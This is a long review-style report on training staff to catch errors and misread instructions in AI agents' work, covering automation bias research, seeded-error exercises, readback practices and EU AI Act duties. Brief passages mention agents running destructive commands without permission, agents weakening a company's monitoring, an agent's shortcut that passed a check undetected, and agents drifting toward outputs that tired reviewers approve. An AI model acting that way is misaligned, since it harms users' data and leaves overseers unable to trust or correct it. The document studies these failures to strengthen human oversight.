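It is less certain whether the workshop improved pupils' judgement of prompts. Those who attended also accepted slightly fewer of the complete prompts, 74.4% compared with 79.2%. Their d′ was higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.28, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed. Pupils who hadn't attended got worse results when they replaced a complete prompt with their own, so suspicion didn't help them unless they knew what a good prompt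 needed.

The workshop exercises came from different subjects than the test, so some of what the pupils learned seems to have carried over. But the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Also, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test.

The study also casts doubt on the common practice of evaluating courses with questionnaires. Pupils' answers to questions about AI and about their own thinking had almost no relation to how well they did. An employer who asks staff after a course whether they feel more careful will learn little about how they review.

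Training can also improve the AI's output rather than the person's judgement of it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items in survival scenarios, first alone and then with an AI assistant. When people passed their own mistakes to the assistant, its advice got worse, and so did their final rankings. When people had been trained to write prompts, the assistant repeated fewer of their wrong rankings, but their mistakes still affected its advice. A reviewer could similarly avoid telling an agent which answer she expects when she asks it to check a figure.

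Longer and broader education may help more than a short course. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they didn't seem readier to accept correct advice. If the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, then in signal detection terms the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad. However, people who get into West Point differ from the public in many ways besides their training.

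### Lessons on where a system fails

Training can teach people which mistakes to expect from the system they use, rather than only that AI makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations as a possible remedy for automation bias. This more specific training can work only if the system's errors fall into patterns that people can learn.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching:

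coverage = wrong outputs with the pattern / all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs with the pattern / right outputs with the pattern

Suppose an agent gets 40 expense claims wrong in a month. It handled 80 claims in foreign currencies and got 30 wrong and 50 right. The pattern "foreign currency" has a coverage of 30/40, or 75%, and an error ratio of 30/50, or 0.6. A reviewer who learned this one pattern would know where to look for three quarters of the errors.

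Real models' errors may not fall into a few types that people can be taught to recognise. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one in three wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a lesson on that type would have left out nearly nine in ten of its errors.

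Both models are old, and the comparison covers a single set of problems. But its result fits what Kelly and colleagues found with current models, which often failed one question and correctly answered three nearly identical ones. As models improve, there may be fewer patterns for reviewers to learn, which would make it harder to teach people to recognise errors.

People can learn the patterns in a model's failures, at least roughly. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people, recruited from doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. After a lesson on the model's strengths and weaknesses, the participants considered the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting where the model would fail. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing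 the questions a second time.

The lesson also made people's predictions worse on some topics. The share of correct predictions rose from 60% to 92% for elementary maths but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios, apparently because people applied some of the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. A reviewer who has learned that an agent struggles with foreign currencies might likewise check everything else too little.

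Knowing where a model fails doesn't always lead to better answers. Stringham and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people similar patterns, but the lessons didn't make people's answers more accurate when they worked with a language model. Someone may realise that a model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. This is less of a problem for a reviewer, who can pass a doubtful output to a specialist.

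### Warnings and instructions to verify

The cheapest intervention is to tell people to check. Skitka's report to NASA describes a second experiment that compared ways of doing so, later published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). It used the same flight simulation and the same warning about the aid as the first, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, but this time the researchers varied the training:

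| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Students learned that they must verify them | 3.31 |
| Students learned about omission and commission errors, how to avoid them, and that they must verify | 2.59 |

Only the training about the two errors made a significant difference. Telling students they had to verify, adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction, and having students work in pairs did not. This supports the premise that instruction can change what people do, provided it explains the mistake they are likely to make.

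The result is also compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias cannot be prevented by training, if "prevented" means eliminated. Students with the best training still followed 43% of the instructions that conflicted with their own instruments.

None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that an instruction on the screen prompts a student to verify it, but nothing prompts her to look for an event the aid doesn't announce, so she has to watch the gauges constantly. Similarly, a reviewer could learn to check every contract on an agent's list and still never open the ones the agent left out.

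Skitka doesn't report how often the trained students ignored correct instructions, so we can't tell whether the training improved their judgement or just made them more suspicious. Students with the ordinary training rejected 36% of the wrong instructions, and those who learned about the two errors rejected 57%. If the first group ignored 5% of correct instructions and the second about 13%, their d′ would be the same and the improvement would come entirely from suspicion. That seems unlikely, because students who looked at the gauges would have seen which instructions were right.

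In a more recent experiment, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on how to classify images and made the advice worse over time. Calls for scepticism didn't improve people's performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, the German research centre where they work. An email reminding staff that "AI can make mistakes" is much closer to these calls than to Skitka's lesson on the two errors.

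### Practice with a system that fails

People may learn more from seeing a system fail than from being warned that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the researchers made sure those students found out. It worked perfectly for the others.

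The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults during training. The latter group had also looked at the instruments more often while everything seemed normal.

By the time the aid missed another fault later in the session, the gap had almost closed (22% and 18%). The other students had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the trained students had from practice. The benefit of the training was that people caught the first failure, which matters a lot if it is a large payment to the wrong account.

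The practice didn't help with a different kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the session, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey's group with the opposite result. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful for missed alarms.

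The experiments weaken the premise that training carries over to errors it didn't cover. They involved few people, but the second nearly mirrors the first, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function a system has. For an agent that reads invoices, picks out the urgent ones and drafts payments, that would mean practice with misread amounts, overlooked urgent invoices and payments drafted to the wrong supplier.

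About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Either they showed the strong form of automation bias or they didn't understand what the readings meant. Telling these students to check more would not have helped, and they needed more than practice in checking.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Another approach is to have people make their own decision before they see the system's recommendation, so that the recommendation can't replace their search for evidence. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can go on. It is a way of organising the work rather than a form of training, but reviewers can learn to do it as a habit.

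Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such steps in 2021. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises their finding that, in single decisions, withholding information or making people commit to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

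Deciding first can also replace one mistake with another. The doctors in Cabitza's study, who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice, mostly resisted wrong advice but also kept many wrong diagnoses. To improve her d′ (her ability to tell correct work from incorrect work), a reviewer who decides first has to look again whenever she disagrees with the agent.

The method is harder to use with agents. A doctor can interpret a scan before seeing the AI's opinion, but a reviewer can't do a two-hour job herself before she looks at the agent's version. She could estimate part of the result first, such as the rough size of a total.

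The test closest to this kind of work is Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues' *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Participants first gave an initial opinion. Depending on their group, they then answered questions about the plan's assumptions, questions about what would happen if a key step changed, both or neither. Finally, they gave feedback on the plan and the draft.

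People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who answered the "what if" questions, but they didn't do significantly better than people who answered no questions. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with none. These results are weaker than the conclusion in their abstract, which is that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance most effectively.

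The two analyses point in opposite directions, so the experiment gives no good reason to add such questions to a review. The separate interviews suggest that the questions led some participants to go back to plan steps and source documents they had skipped. But the extra reading apparently wasn't enough to make them better at finding the errors. Participants also rated the two sets of questions together as the most helpful, although people who got both sets did no better than people who got none.

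The questions came after participants had seen the plan and formed a first opinion, so the study didn't test the effect of deciding before seeing it. But many organisations would probably ask the questions at that point too, because a checklist is easier to add to a review than a blind first attempt.

### Seeded errors with feedback

Reviewers usually find out that they missed an error only if someone else notices it later, so they get little chance to learn from their misses. If the organisation seeds an error in the work, it can tell the reviewer straight away whether she caught it. Airports train baggage screeners this way. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that the image was artificial.

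Seeding errors in an agent's work could address several causes of automation bias at once. It makes errors less rare, interrupts the agent's steady record and gives the reviewer practice with specific failures, which helped Bahner's students. The organisation can choose errors that the agent hasn't yet made but plausibly could. It has to remove the seeded errors before anyone acts on the output.

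The idea that training reduces automation bias deserves much more evidence than it has. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes seeding flaws into the work of AI agents at the companies that develop AI, where automated monitors do most of the reviewing and pass possible problems to people. The companies would report how many of the flaws got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. According to the proposal, nobody has yet published such a test of those reviewers. Unless the company showed reviewers what they had missed, the test would only measure how well they review, not train them.

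Anthropic planted a dangerous command in much the same way, but to measure how often its testers refused it rather than to train them. Dissanayake's study comes closer to testing feedback. Its programmers fixed more hidden faults after learning how their first solutions had done, but they had also had more practice by then, and the results don't cover needless changes to correct code.

Feedback can easily teach reviewers to be more suspicious without improving their judgment. In Kunar's mammogram experiment, false feedback about missed cancers made people more suspicious but no better at telling images with cancer from those without. If a reviewer hears only about the errors she missed, the obvious way to improve her record is to reject more. If she also hears about the good outputs she sent back, she has a reason to look for what distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

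Some kinds of error are harder to seed well than others. A wrong total takes seconds to seed, while a believable omission may require someone to remove all trace of a contract from a report. Bahner's results suggest that if an organisation seeds mostly wrong totals, its reviewers will get better at finding wrong totals but not necessarily omissions.

### How long it lasts, and whether it works with agents

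There is almost no evidence that the effects of training last. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, and Skitka's and Bahner's students took the test immediately after training. An organisation that trains its staff once a year needs the effect to last for months.

There are reasons to expect the effect of training to fade. People in Parasuraman's simulator soon became less vigilant with a consistent system. Dissanayake's programmers became more cautious after a visible failure, but that caution may have worn off just as quickly. Similarly, a reviewer who is vigilant after a course may become less so after approving several hundred good invoices in a row.

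Mistakes at work could renew the effect of training, as the first missed alarm did for Bahner's students, but only if reviewers notice them. A fault in a life-support system soon shows up on the instruments, whereas a reviewer may never find out that an agent's report left out a contract, and would then count the report as another success.

The older experiments also gave people an unusually good way to check the aid. Skitka's students had gauges on the same screen and knew that the gauges were always right, so they could verify what the aid told them at a glance. A reviewer of an agent's work can sometimes check as easily, for example by comparing a payment with an order. But when she reviews a forty-page report, she first has to work out which claims could be wrong and where she could check them. Dissanayake's programmers mostly failed at that stage, and a lesson about automation bias doesn't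 teach that skill.

Agents also change faster than cockpit instruments. A course about an agent's trouble with foreign currencies becomes outdated when the supplier replaces the underlying model. The new version may handle currencies well but misread dates. Staff who remember the course would then keep sending back correct foreign invoices and approve invoices with the wrong due date.

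## How to teach staff to catch a misread instruction

To catch a misread request, a reviewer has to compare the agent's reading of it with what the requester meant. A lesson on the agent's typical faults doesn't prepare her for this, because every figure may be right in work that answers a different question. She can learn six checks for making the comparison. They start from the request rather than the habits of a particular model, so they should stay useful when the supplier replaces the model.

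### Before the agent starts

Before she delegates a job, the requester can write down in a few lines what would count as done: what the result is for, what belongs in it, what doesn't, and roughly how large it should be. The most useful line is often a borderline case with its answer, such as "a customer who cancelled last week doesn't count", because it settles a definition she might not have thought to give.

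Such a note covers only the choices its writer thought of. Few people booking a flight would think to write "don't pay with my own card". A reviewer who didn't make the request has to ask the person who did, because otherwise the note would record only her guess at what that person wanted.

She can also have the agent restate the request and list its assumptions before it acts. Repeating the request in the same words won't reveal a misreading, so she should ask what the agent would include, what it would leave out and how it would treat a few borderline cases. If it replies that it will count a software licence as unused after 30 days, she can correct it in one sentence.

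The list will contain only the assumptions the model states, and it may omit the one that matters because the request looked complete. The agent may also later depart from its restatement of the request, as agents do from their plans, so staff still need to review the result.

### When the work comes back

The reviewer should reread the original request before she opens the output. Otherwise she may interpret the request's words based on the output, like the manager who checked ten "unused" licences against the agent's definition. Rereading takes seconds and can reveal a departure from the wording, but not an error in the wording or a second meaning she doesn't know.

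She then compares the request with the output on scope, definitions, dates, amounts, recipients and exclusions. For each, she checks how the agent interpreted the request and whether the details are accurate. In the programming sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, complaints about agents breaking limits made up a growing share of developers' complaints, even as the overall complaint rate fell. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Comparing scope would catch that quickly. But if nobody stated any exclusions, the reviewer has only the requester's note to compare the output with.

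To look for what is missing from an agent's output, a reviewer needs another source. If the agent has listed the contracts that expire this year, she can pick a few expiring contracts from the company's files and see whether they are on the list. The check fails if her source reflects the same misreading, for example if it is a saved report that already leaves out short contracts.

The last check is for actions nobody asked for. The reviewer can skim the action record for steps that send, delete, pay for or change something, and match each one to the request. Tang and colleagues found agents running destructive commands without permission, including changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk. This check won't reveal a misreading that involves only expected kinds of action, because an agent that emails the wrong customers makes the same kind of tool calls as one that emails the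 right ones. It can also miss side effects in other software, such as tickets that close automatically after a reply.

In the invoice-reminder job, the manager meant single invoices above $1,000, but the agent applied the limit to each customer's total. The request fit both readings, so rereading it wouldn't have revealed the mistake. A note that a customer with four invoices of $310 should get no email would have ruled out the agent's reading, and a restatement of the request that mentioned total balances would have revealed the misunderstanding. If the agent had instead skipped invoices less than 30 days late, the manager could have discovered this by picking overdue customers from the ledger and looking for their emails.

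### When people repeat instructions back

The restatement check resembles the readback in air traffic control, in which a pilot repeats the controller's instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of radio traffic from a control centre in Kansas City. Pilots made nine readback errors in response to 1,169 clearances and instructions, a rate of 0.77%, and controllers corrected seven of them. A 1993 study found almost the same error rate.

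*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald et al., 2017) cites studies of airport towers from the 1990s in which air traffic controllers left 40% of pilots' wrong readbacks uncorrected. In a later study of approach control, they left 92% uncorrected, though differences in method may explain much of the gap.

A correct readback can also fail to expose an error if the controller doesn't compare it with what they meant to say. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, analysed 386 incident reports, most of them from pilots and controllers describing their own mistakes. In 47% of the errors, the pilot repeated the instruction wrongly and the controller didn't correct it. In another 18%, the controller overlooked their own mistake in a correct readback, or didn't correct a pilot's wrong statement of their intentions. These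 shares don't apply to everyday flying, because people correct most errors on the spot and never report them.

Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to check each readback against their written notes on the flight, much as a requester compares an agent's restatement with her own note. They also want pilots to say "Climbing to 230" instead of "Roger, 230", so that the controller can hear what the pilot takes the number to mean.

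Medical teams have a similar practice called closed-loop communication, in which whoever receives an instruction repeats it back to the person who gave it. CRICO's *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (2017) summarises a study that concluded the practice could help teams treating injured children finish tasks sooner. But staff often skip it. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, a study of trauma teams, found closed-loop communication in only 3.6% of what team members said with real patients, compared with 7.7% in simulations. They were more likely to answer "yes" or "OK". Like an agent's "I'll send the reminders now", these replies show little about how the listener understood the instruction.

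Hospitals have also tested a more thorough version for handovers, when a doctor ending a shift passes her patients to the next doctor. In the I-PASS format, she covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, and situation awareness and contingency plans. The final S stands for "synthesis by receiver", in which the incoming doctor repeats back what she has understood.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of introducing I-PASS on children's wards in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and senior doctors later watched their handovers and gave feedback. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%, and cases of preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3, a drop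 of 30%. Handovers took about as long as before.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from readback. The hospitals introduced the whole programme at once, and the study compared each hospital with its own past rather than a control group. Readback became more common at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the programme caused the improvement or tell which parts mattered most.

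Later results are mixed. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handoff Program* reports that harm related to handovers fell by 47% across 32 hospitals, but this figure depends on junior doctors' own reports. In a randomised trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina (2021), staff followed the format significantly more closely after the programme began, yet the rate of preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital. That result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third.

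Staff may also be slow to adopt the receiver's summary. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* reports that an audit after workshops at Dongola Specialized Hospital found improvement in most parts of the handover, but the share of handovers with a receiver's summary fell from 37.8% to 2.7%. By the next audit, compliance was high for nearly all parts. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* says the programme's most evident limitation was the difficulty of keeping staff to the format.

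### What carries over to agents

Readback is good at catching words that changed in transmission, such as a misheard radio frequency. An agent receives typed text and will seldom mistake $1,000 for $10,000, so having it repeat the words tests very little. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication deals with how accurately a signal arrives, but as Abbaschian points out, two people can receive the same signal perfectly and still interpret it differently.

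Pilots and controllers are less likely to misunderstand each other because controllers use regulated phrases and both sides know the airport. Chen and colleagues studied 150 exchanges at Kennedy airport in New York and found that readbacks often differed from the instruction without the controller treating the difference as an error. In one exchange, the pilot left out a right turn and the controller did not correct him or her, perhaps because the turn was obvious from the destination. A manager and an agent share much less knowledge that could help them work out what an incomplete message means.

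As in ordinary conversation, the useful reply shows how the listener understood the words. An agent can do this by giving a count, a list of names or a decision on a borderline case.

However, a doctor who summarises a handover is describing the understanding she will act on that night, whereas a restatement by an agent is another piece of generated text, and the agent's later actions may not follow from it. The aviation reports also suggest that some requesters will read a wrong restatement and approve it. Many of the pilots had accepted the clearance they expected to hear, and a requester who expects to have been understood could make the same mistake.

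### Teaching people to state requirements

People can learn to leave less out of their requests. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 people with little prompt-writing experience to one of two 40-minute courses. Before and after the course, participants studied examples of a working program, such as a travel adviser or noughts and crosses, and wrote instructions for a language model to reproduce it.

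One group watched a video about prompt writing and practised with ChatGPT. The other group practised only stating requirements. A tutoring chatbot compared the second group's requirements with a reference list and hinted at anything missing or wrong.

The score averaged the share of requirements that a participant stated correctly and the share of intended features that appeared in the model's output. The group that practised requirements improved from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the other group gained only 0.7 points. After the course, people in the first group left out an average of 3.2 requirements, down from 5.6, but got slightly more wrong (0.7, up from 0.5). Omissions seem to be the more serious problem, because the model's output tended to be worse when people left out more requirements, while the number of wrong ones made almost no difference.

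Participants could also revise one of their prompts after seeing what ChatGPT did with it. Of the 15 people who had practised requirements, eight meaningfully changed theirs, compared with two of the 15 in the other group. This part of the study most resembles review, because a reviewer who suspects a misreading also has to look at an output and work out what the request left out.

The trial was small, the test came straight after the course, and the trained group still scored below 50% on average. Participants also had examples of the result they were aiming for. A manager who delegates a job has to work out her own requirements, with no reference list to check for anything she has missed.

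Ma and colleagues tested how people write requests. Two studies from 2026 come closer to the subject. Ghosh and colleagues added questions to the review of an AI's plans, with no clear benefit, and the pupils in Clerc's workshop learned to accept fewer incomplete prompts. None of the three studies tested training people to notice when an agent has misread an instruction. The six checks are therefore reasonable precautions, but how many misreadings a trained reviewer would catch with them remains an open question.

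### A proposed exercise with paired outputs

In one part of Ma's course, when someone wrote a vague requirement for a game of Tetris, such as "Use keys to move pieces", the software could respond with a version in which the pieces also moved upwards. This deliberate misreading showed the writer what the requirement had left open. The following exercise adapts the idea for reviewers but has not been tested.

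The trainer chooses a request with two sensible readings and prepares an accurate output for each. Suppose a support manager asks for "the average time to resolve tickets in March". One output covers the tickets that customers opened in March, and the other covers the tickets that staff closed in March. The arithmetic is right in both, and a short note about the manager's purpose determines which one she wanted:

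| What the manager wants to know | Tickets opened in March | Tickets closed in March |
|---|---|---|
| How long customers who wrote in March had to wait | Approve | Reject |
| How old the tickets were that staff finished in March | Reject | Approve |

Each output is correct for one note and a misreading of the other, so learners can't do well by rejecting whatever looks unusual. Some pairs should differ only in what they leave out, since Bahner's students improved only at catching the kind of failure they had practised. An organisation could base the requests on misreadings that its own staff have corrected.

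In the first round, learners see both outputs side by side and describe how the readings differ. They then see one output at a time, as they would at work, and approve or reject it. To get credit for rejecting a misread output, they must name the reading they think the agent used. After each answer, the trainer shows them the other output and the check that would have exposed the difference. The trainer also tells them which good outputs they rejected and which misreadings they missed.

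The score counts both kinds of mistake:

score = share of misread outputs rejected − share of faultless outputs rejected

Suppose a test has 12 misread outputs and 12 faultless ones, and a reviewer's score is the share of misread outputs she rejects minus the share of faultless ones she rejects. A reviewer who rejects 9 misread outputs and 2 faultless ones scores 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58. Another who rejects 11 misread outputs and 7 faultless ones scores about 0.33, although she caught more misreadings. Approving everything and rejecting everything both score 0. The measure is cruder than d′, but it can still be calculated when someone rejects all the outputs of one kind or none of them, which would make d′ infinite or undefined.

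A test of 24 outputs is too short to rank individual staff. If learners didn't have to name the reading, someone who tossed a coin for each output would score 0.33 or more about one time in 13. The average score of a large group would be more reliable, so an organisation could use the exercise to find out whether the training works. It would randomly assign reviewers to the exercise or to a general AI lesson of the same length, then test both groups on new requests immediately and again a few months later. In the later test, only a few outputs should be based on misread requests, because reviewers at work would rarely see a batch in which half were.

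## What trained reviewers need from their organisation

A reviewer could do well in every exercise described so far and still approve bad work, because she has too many requests to check or no power to stop the agent. Some researchers argue that relying on her at all is a mistake, because it lets the organisation blame an individual for the faults of a system and claim that somebody is checking.

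### The case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, more than half of which were enacted or proposed laws, and found two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require. The policies also make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. Green calls this "a false sense of security". When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who made the final decision.

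Green wrote mainly about systems that produce one prediction at a time, such as a risk score for a judge. Passi and Singh make a similar argument about agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. They warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others caused, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

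A biology laboratory tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only by retracing how the agent had reached its answer. An employer that had told a reviewer to check only the final figures could hardly blame her for approving these.

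Reviewing an agent's steps can also take a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing that work, and so become worse at judging it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and agents will produce more of them. They predict this but don't measure it. Passi also worked on *The Oversight Fallacy* and on Dhanorkar's interviews with developers, so the three publications aren't independent.

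The critics are right that a course can't make up for an impossible job, but their evidence doesn't show that review is useless. The programmers in Dissanayake's study fixed 39% of the hidden faults, which is far too few to rely on but much better than none. The critics don't want to abolish review either. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. Green is right to put the burden of proof on the organisation, which shouldn't count on its reviewers to catch errors until it has tested whether they do.

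### Conditions for useful review

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Being able to pause an agent is of little use to a reviewer who can't tell when to do so. An organisation can do most to meet these conditions by giving reviewers time, expertise, the authority to refuse, a few well-chosen checkpoints and automated monitoring to support them.

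An employer can easily estimate how much time reviews will take. If a reviewer has two hours a day to check requests that need six, her employer can find more reviewers or decide which requests don't need approval. If it does neither, it is choosing to leave most of the requests unchecked. The Government of Canada tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent will require and how they will resource it.

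Reviewers need expertise in the subject of the work as well as in AI. IMDA gives the example of people who use agents to write software but may not know enough about engineering to judge how robust the code is. General training on automation bias would not give them that knowledge.

Reviewers need more authority than a "reject" button gives them. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access to other systems, demand that it repeat the work, or contest an output before anyone relies on it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who approves an output shouldn't benefit from it. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on the contracts an agent drafts has a reason to review them less carefully.

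This advice is hard to apply to semantic misalignment, because the sales manager may be the only person who knows what she meant by the request. One solution is to split the review. She confirms that the agent understood her, and a colleague with nothing to gain decides whether the contract can go out.

The official texts differ on which actions should have a checkpoint. IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. The Government of Canada wants a confirmation step whenever an agent sends, publishes or approves something, spends money, or updates records, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. In a busy office that could mean hundreds of confirmations a day, and the World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints may turn into routine approvals.

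High stakes alone don't make a checkpoint worthwhile. The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, p × d × L > c, also depends on d, the chance that the check would reveal the error. Suppose an agent asks to delete 5,000 files and the reviewer sees only the name of the folder. The possible loss is enormous, but d is close to zero, so asking for her approval does almost nothing to prevent a mistake. The organisation would do better to remove the agent's permission to delete files, or to keep a backup that the agent can't change or delete.

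Tencent, the Chinese technology company, describes its own compromise in a case study that IMDA published. Tencent's programming agent reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and each approval lasts for one session. When the agent proposes a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command would do. It can also ask again about a type of command the user has already allowed if the new command looks suspicious. The case study doesn't report whether Tencent's engineers catch more mistakes this way.

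Software can take over checks that need no judgement, such as whether a supplier's bank account matches the one on file. IMDA recommends automatic alerts for events such as repeated failed tool calls, and blocking an action if the person who should approve it can't be reached. The Government of Canada wants agents' actions logged in a system that the agents can't change, which is sensible given OpenAI's report of agents that weakened its monitoring. But a matching bank account doesn't show whether the manager wanted to pay the supplier this month.

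### What the guidance says about reviewers themselves

Official advice has become more specific over 2026. In the January version of its framework, IMDA told organisations to train reviewers and regularly audit how effective they were, but didn't suggest what to measure. Version 1.5, published in May, suggests measuring the override rate and the time people take to respond. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, and says organisations can require a written reason before anyone approves or rejects a high-risk action.

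In a playbook published with the consultancy Capgemini in May 2026, the World Economic Forum acknowledges that agents may act faster than people can review and that supervisors may not understand the work. Its remedies include rotating approvers, setting time limits for escalating problems, and holding regular exercises on cases with known answers, which serve much the same purpose as seeded errors. Rotation might stop a reviewer from becoming too trusting after months of good outputs, but her replacement will know less about what each requester usually means. Rotation may therefore reduce automation bias but make misreadings harder to catch.

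The Government of Canada warns of "automation drift", in which staff gradually come to treat an agent's rankings or summaries as decisions. It advises departments to watch for overreliance and refresh training when necessary. Experts should also occasionally do the agent's task by hand and compare the results, which may show that the agent or the staff need retraining.

An organisation can follow all of this advice without learning whether its reviewers catch errors. None of the three texts gives a minimum catch rate or an acceptable override rate, which is probably wise, since the right figures would depend on the agent and the work.

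### What EU law requires in December 2026

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act directly concern reviewers. Article 4 covers staff training, and Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 weakened Article 4 and delayed Article 14.

Article 4 now applies to organisations that use AI systems in their work, whatever the level of risk. It used to require them to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", which doesn't require employers to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Legislators said the earlier, stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

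The Act's definition of AI literacy, which the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces on its page *AI literacy*, covers the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and an awareness of its risks, but doesn't mention catching errors. An employer might try to meet the duty with a short text on how chatbots work, but Puppart and Aru found that such a text didn't stop students from following wrong answers. The article that sets the duty also requires employers to consider the context in which staff will use the system, so a company whose staff approve payments has good reason to offer more than a short text.

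Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

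Neither of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only sends invoice reminders would probably not count as high-risk even then, so Article 4 would remain the Act's main provision on training the people who review it.

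Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), doubt that a duty to make people aware of automation bias will achieve much. The duty falls mainly on the provider, but the bias also comes from the setting where people use the system, which the provider doesn't control. A company that sells recruitment software can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop an employer from giving each recruiter 300 applications a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also think the duty would be hard to enforce, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act draw on research about the bias.

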